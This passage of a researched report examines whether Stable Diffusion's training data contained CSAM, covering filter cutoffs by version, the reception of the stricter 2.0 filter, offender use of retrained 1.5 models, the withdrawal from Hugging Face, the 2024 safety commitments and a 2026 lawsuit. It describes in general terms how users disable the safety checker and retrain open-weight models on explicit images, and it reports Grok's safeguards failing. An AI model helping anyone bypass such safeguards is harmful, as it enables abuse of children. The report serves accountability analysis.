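Version 1.5 came with a safety checker, an output filter that compares finished pictures with a hidden list of unwanted concepts. People who run the model on their own computers can turn the filter off.

### What each cutoff would have removed

LAION reported that most of its matches with known CSAM scored at the very top of the p_unsafe scale. If the 92 samples below 0.95 were among the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied, and the rest scored higher, about 97% scored above 0.95.

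Suppose a training set started with 100 links to known CSAM, of which 97 scored above 0.95 and three below. Versions 1.1 to 1.5 had no cutoff, so this test would have removed none of them. Version 2.0's cutoff of 0.1 would have removed the 97, plus any of the other three that scored above 0.1. For version 2.1, any new cutoff up to 0.95 would still have removed the 97, while a higher one would have let in some images from the range where most of the known CSAM was. The effect for XL cannot be calculated because Stability AI did not publish a cutoff for it.

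The 97% figure is probably too high, because Thiel's starting point favoured CSAM with high scores and his later search for similar images only partly corrected this. The 92 low-scoring samples therefore show that such cases exist, but they are not a reliable measure of how common they are.

The Stable Diffusion 2.0 filter very probably removed most of the known CSAM from the model's training data, although its developers designed it to remove pornography in general. Stability AI deserves credit for introducing the filter a year before the Stanford report, at a setting that the model card fairly called "conservative".

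### The stricter filter and its reception

Stability AI published version 2.0 on its own pages on 24 November 2022, about a month after Runway's release, and the licence named the company as a copyright owner. Its developers trained the model from scratch, so it carried over nothing the 1.x models had learned from unfiltered images. DeepFloyd, a team at Stability AI, had put together the new training subset.

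Many users did not want the filter. Some had said so during the October dispute, when rumours of one were already circulating in the Hugging Face thread. One argued that a model which had never seen a naked body would draw clothed people badly, as an art student would. Another predicted that restrictions would "only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade". That prediction was largely right. In his 2023 report, Thiel wrote that users were dissatisfied with the more heavily filtered versions and that 1.5 was still the most popular model for generating explicit images. The filter may not have been the only reason, since 2.0 also interpreted prompts with a different program, and prompts that had worked well with the old models could give different results.

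Stability AI released version 2.1 within weeks. According to the High Court of Justice, the company trained the model further and changed the explicit-content filter's setting. Given the complaints, it presumably loosened the filter. Copies of the 2.1 model card hosted by Hugging Face and Microsoft still give the cutoff as 0.1, but the wording matches the 2.0 card, so that passage probably describes the original setting.

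The company stopped describing its training data when it released the XL models in 2023. The XL model cards do not explain how the company trained the models, and they omit the earlier warning about adult content. Both sides in the Getty case agreed that XL also used subsets of LAION-5B. Version 1.6, which followed in November 2023, is based on XL's design despite its number, and customers could use it only through Stability AI's servers. So when the company cited its "filtered subset" that December, outsiders could check the claim in detail for version 2.0, but not for its newest models. Stable Diffusion 3 came out in 2024, after the statement, and in its later transparency report the company did not say which versions its training-data checks covered.

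Stability AI also said that it "only hosts versions of Stable Diffusion that include filters". This probably meant filters on training data. If so, the documents show that it had not always been true, because the company had offered the 1.x models through its own API. The company later dropped them, but the judgment gives no date, so it is unclear whether they were still available when the company made the statement.

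## What happened to the models in use: critics, withdrawal and the 2026 lawsuit

The rest of Stability AI's December 2023 statement was about how people used its models. The company said it prohibited unlawful use and filtered prompts and outputs on its own platform. There is little reason to doubt either claim, but the offenders that researchers observed mostly used modified copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their own computers, where Stability AI's filters did not operate and the company had no practical way to enforce its rules.

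### What the hosted filters could reach

Stability AI's transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025 gives the fullest account of the hosted service. Text filters check each prompt, and a classifier checks uploaded pictures for explicit content. The company also compares every upload with Thorn's list of known CSAM and rejects any match. Moderators review flagged material and some unflagged material, and can close accounts. The report covers a later period, so it doesn't establish how good the filters were in December 2023.

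During those twelve months, Stability AI sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that the center received about 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before. Those totals also cover material such as grooming guides, so they do not measure AI-generated CSAM alone, but 13 is still very few. The filters may have deterred people, the company may have missed cases, or offenders may have gone elsewhere. Evidence from offender communities favours the last explanation but doesn't rule out the other two.

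A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer. Stability AI never receives the prompts, so it cannot refuse a request, withhold a picture or close an account. The user can switch off the model's safety checker, train the model further on explicit pictures, and share the new version. The licence still prohibits illegal use, but Stability AI will rarely learn that someone has broken it. Kamachee and colleagues call such terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models.

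A company that hosts its model can intervene, but it may not do so. In late December 2025, people used the image editor in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Grok's parameters were not public, so xAI controlled every request, but its safeguards still failed.

### What offenders used

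Six months before the statement, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence that people were using open-source image models to make CSAM. The Stanford Internet Observatory produced the report with Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds child safety technology. Thorn sampled files from online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. Photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the CSAM that members shared there. About 66% of the AI-generated images looked photorealistic.

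Thorn updated these figures in its November 2024 case study. The photorealistic AI-generated share was still around 1%, but 82.8% of the AI-generated images now looked photorealistic. Thorn also found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to make such material in dark web communities. Users had typically trained these models further on explicit pictures of adults, and some offenders had then trained them on CSAM.

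This is good evidence that the company's prohibition did not stop people from misusing 1.5, but weaker evidence about the scale of the misuse. In the case study, Thorn did not give a sample size or a percentage for 1.5's share, or explain how it determined which model had produced an image. Its sample also covers only offenders who share files in communities it can observe. The finding is also two years old, and Kamachee and colleagues found that by 2025 several newer models, most of them from other companies, dominated the production of explicit AI video.

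Thorn thought that cleaning the training data of version 1.5 would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists who modified the model had been equally careful. That is a point in Stability AI's favour, since it spreads the responsibility more widely. However, the history of version 2.0 suggests that what the original developers leave out can matter a great deal.

### Explicit use by version

Kamachee and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and MIT, compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a site where people share modified models and images made with them. They ran three searches for explicit images for each generation and added up the hits. They also counted the modified models that carried an explicit tag.

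| Generation | Hits for explicit images | Models tagged explicit | Explicit models for each non-explicit one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| XL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The figures for 1.x and XL are minimums because Civitai displays no more than 100,000 results per search. XL's total presumably combines three searches that all reached the limit, so it is unclear from these figures whether XL had more results than 1.x. An image that appeared in two searches was probably counted twice.

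The drop in explicit models from 1.x to 2.x is too large for these problems to explain, but most of it reflects how unpopular 2.x was for any purpose. The number of explicit models fell about 200-fold, while the ratios in the last column imply that non-explicit models fell about 80-fold, from about 75,700 to 930. The filter therefore coincided with a fall in the explicit share of all models, from about a third to a sixth, on top of a general loss of interest that the filter had helped to cause. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in design and in users' tastes may also have contributed.

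The researchers counted explicit material of all kinds that people had chosen to post, most of it presumably legal pictures of adults, and used it as a rough guide to abuse. They did not generate any images to test the models, and what people posted also depended on how many of them liked a model and how they had modified it. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR story republished by Michigan Public, blurred this point by saying that a newer Stability AI model had "generated a higher proportion" of explicit content than version 2.

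*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) tested the models directly by comparing images generated by versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Version 1.5 consistently produced many unsafe images, and 2.1 produced fewer explicit ones when prompts asked for them. XL did better than both, although filtering had not eliminated sexual content altogether. These results are compatible with the usage figures if XL produced fairly little explicit content as published but users found it worth retraining to produce more. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the usage figures that Stability AI had gone back to training on explicit images with XL. The direct test makes that inference less secure, and only the company can settle whether it is correct.

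Stability AI also published Stable Video Diffusion, an open-weight video generator, in 2023. Kamachee and colleagues searched Reddit for ten popular open-weight video models, including this one. It accounted for 46% of the hits in forums for explicit content and 24% in general forums. On Civitai and an archive of Civitai models, however, its share was slightly lower for explicit content than for general content. Stability AI's licence prohibited nonconsensual intimate images, but the researchers found no mention in the model's technical report of filtering explicit training data or testing for explicit output. The company did not reply to their request for more information.

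### Calls to withdraw the models

The best-known demand came from Thiel, in the Stanford report that Stability AI was responding to. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* quotes his recommendation that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without proper safeguards "be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". He said of the model that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", in comments to the Associated Press published in PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. He knew this would not recall existing copies, but he wanted to make the model hard to find outside the darkest parts of the internet.

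Stability AI did not address this recommendation in its statement. The company pointed out that Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, but took no position on whether Runway or the sites hosting the model should withdraw it.

Lloyd Richardson, director of IT at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, criticised the industry as a whole. He told Forbes that curating a billion images responsibly is "a really expensive thing to do", so developers automate as much as they can. He said that some of the CSAM in LAION-5B was already in databases that they could have checked "but didn't". He was not replying to Stability AI, but his criticism applies to it because the company has never said that it compared the training images for its 2022 models with lists of known CSAM before training.

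Thorn wanted hosting sites to remove models trained on CSAM and restore them only after developers had rebuilt them without it. It focused on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and did not discuss Stability AI's December statement. Thorn called the model "a uniquely high risk" even though it was by then working with Stability AI, supplying the company's list of known CSAM and helping to lead a safety initiative the company had joined.

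In August 2024, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Willner made the most direct challenge to the company's position in an IEEE Spectrum article about Stable Diffusion 1.5. They accepted that Runway had created the model but stressed Stability AI's funding. A company spokesperson repeated that Stability AI did not release or maintain version 1.5, and added that it had "implemented robust safeguards" in later models, including filtered training data. The safeguards in later models did not address Harris and Willner's main question, which was why a model that offenders were known to use was still available.

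### The removal from Hugging Face

When Harris and Willner began asking about Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face. Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, calculated that people had downloaded it more than six million times in a month. Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it did not tolerate CSAM and that it encouraged people to use a safer variant, but it did not directly explain why it hosted the model.

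The model disappeared from Hugging Face on Thursday 29 August 2024. Hugging Face told Harris and Willner that it had not removed the model. On Friday, Runway confirmed that it had taken the model down, calling this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News. Harris had contacted Runway only days earlier, and the timing suggests that his questions at least hastened the decision. But Runway did not say so or mention CSAM in its explanation, and LAION released its cleaned dataset that same Friday.

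Stability AI therefore had no part in the one notable withdrawal of 1.5, and could not have deleted Runway's page itself. In October 2022, however, it had asked Hugging Face to take the model down because it believed its intellectual property was at stake. There is no sign that it made a similar request after the Stanford report.

The model remained available after its removal. Civitai continued to offer it, along with hundreds of modified versions, and told Harris and Willner that it would act only on evidence of misuse. Other users soon put a copy back on Hugging Face, where it was still available in November 2025 with a download count of about 2.36 million. The site's counter normally covers the previous month. If it did here, downloads were well below the figure Allen had calculated but still very high for a three-year-old model that its publisher had withdrawn.

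### The 2024 commitments

In April 2024, Stability AI joined Safety by Design, an initiative led by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Ten companies signed up at the start, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promised to avoid training data with a known risk of containing CSAM, and to "detect, remove, and report" any CSAM it found. The signatories also agreed to address the risk that a model trained on both pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults may learn to combine the two.

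That July, the company joined the Internet Watch Foundation, the British charity whose fingerprints LAION had used in its recheck. Membership gave Stability AI access to the charity's list of known CSAM, according to the charity's *Stability AI joins IWF’s mission to make internet a safer space* (2024). The company probably checked its training data against this list after July 2024, too late to protect the 2022 models or inform the December 2023 statement.

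Stability AI said in its transparency report that its training data came from the public internet, partners, and synthetic data made by its own researchers. It said it did not collect from adult websites or the dark web. Avoiding those sources is sensible but would not exclude all CSAM, because some of the material Stanford found in LAION-5B came from mainstream sites such as Reddit and WordPress.

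The company gave its result for CSAM in training data as "0%", although the heading called for a number of instances. The bigger problem is that it did not give the size of the subset it had checked, and a result of zero would mean very little if that subset was only 1% of the images. Other companies in the initiative were clearer. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported that it had audited all its datasets and found nothing. Google reported finding CSAM while preparing training data in 2025 and passing it on to the authorities. In the web version of its report, Stability AI did not say whether it had kept pictures of children separate from sexual pictures of adults, although this was one of its 2024 commitments.

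Stability AI said it had stress-tested all its generative models and found no CSAM-related problems in any of them. Its testers used prompts about adult nudity and sexual activity as a stand-in for CSAM. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and could not make it produce CSAM. These tests are useful checks on a model as published, but Stability AI did not say whether anyone repeated them after retraining the model on explicit images, which is how offenders had adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5.

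Nobody outside the company has verified the report. Participants in Safety by Design could answer a detailed survey or rely on a report they had already published, and Stability AI relied on its report. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) linked to it and stated that Thorn had not "independently confirmed, investigated or audited" any company's information. Companies that took the survey could also ask Thorn to list the promises they had yet to fulfil. There was no such list for Stability AI because it had not taken the survey.

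### The 2026 lawsuit

On 16 March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee, two of them minors, sued xAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) did not name Stability AI as a defendant. On 14 July, an amended version added two plaintiffs with claims about Grok and made Stability AI a defendant in connection with the original three. The original three allege that someone altered real photos of them into CSAM with a phone app that "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", Michigan Public reported.

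The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI built its first models with a dataset "known to contain CSAM", as their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, put it in a press release. They also allege that after users rejected a version with stronger safeguards, the company removed those safeguards from its next release to win users back. They are suing under a federal trafficking law, state law and Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation claim damages. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photos were turned into sexual images with apps built on Stability AI's models.

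The first allegation depends on what the company knew, and when. "Known to contain CSAM" would be true of LAION-5B after December 2023 even if nobody at Stability AI knew in 2022. The plaintiffs go further, alleging that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 despite knowing that it had been trained on CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. The public evidence for that is thin, and the LAION engineer's 2021 warning about a possibility does not prove knowledge. The plaintiffs may also have trouble showing that Stability AI released the model, since CompVis published the first versions on its own pages.

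The allegation about safeguards is better supported, since Stability AI changed version 2.0's strict filter within weeks, after users complained. Proving that the company dropped the filter for XL is harder, because it has not disclosed that model's training data and the evidence from usage and testing conflicts. The plaintiffs also argue that a company that knows its model can produce explicit images should foresee that people will use it to make CSAM, an argument that does not require any CSAM in the training data.

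Neither NPR nor CyberScoop identified which version the app used. If it was 1.5, Stability AI can repeat its 2023 argument that Runway released the model. It could not use that defence for XL, which it developed and released itself. Either way, the company could argue that the app's developer and the person who used it were responsible for the harm.

Stability AI did not respond to CyberScoop. It told NPR that "any suggestion that safety is not a top priority for us is categorically wrong", and that it had "implemented robust safeguards" and worked with civil society groups and other companies to strengthen them. NPR reported no answer from the company about the app, the training data or the alleged removal of safeguards. As of early December 2026, the amended complaint appears to be the latest public filing concerning Stability AI in the case, and no court has ruled on the allegations against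 the company.
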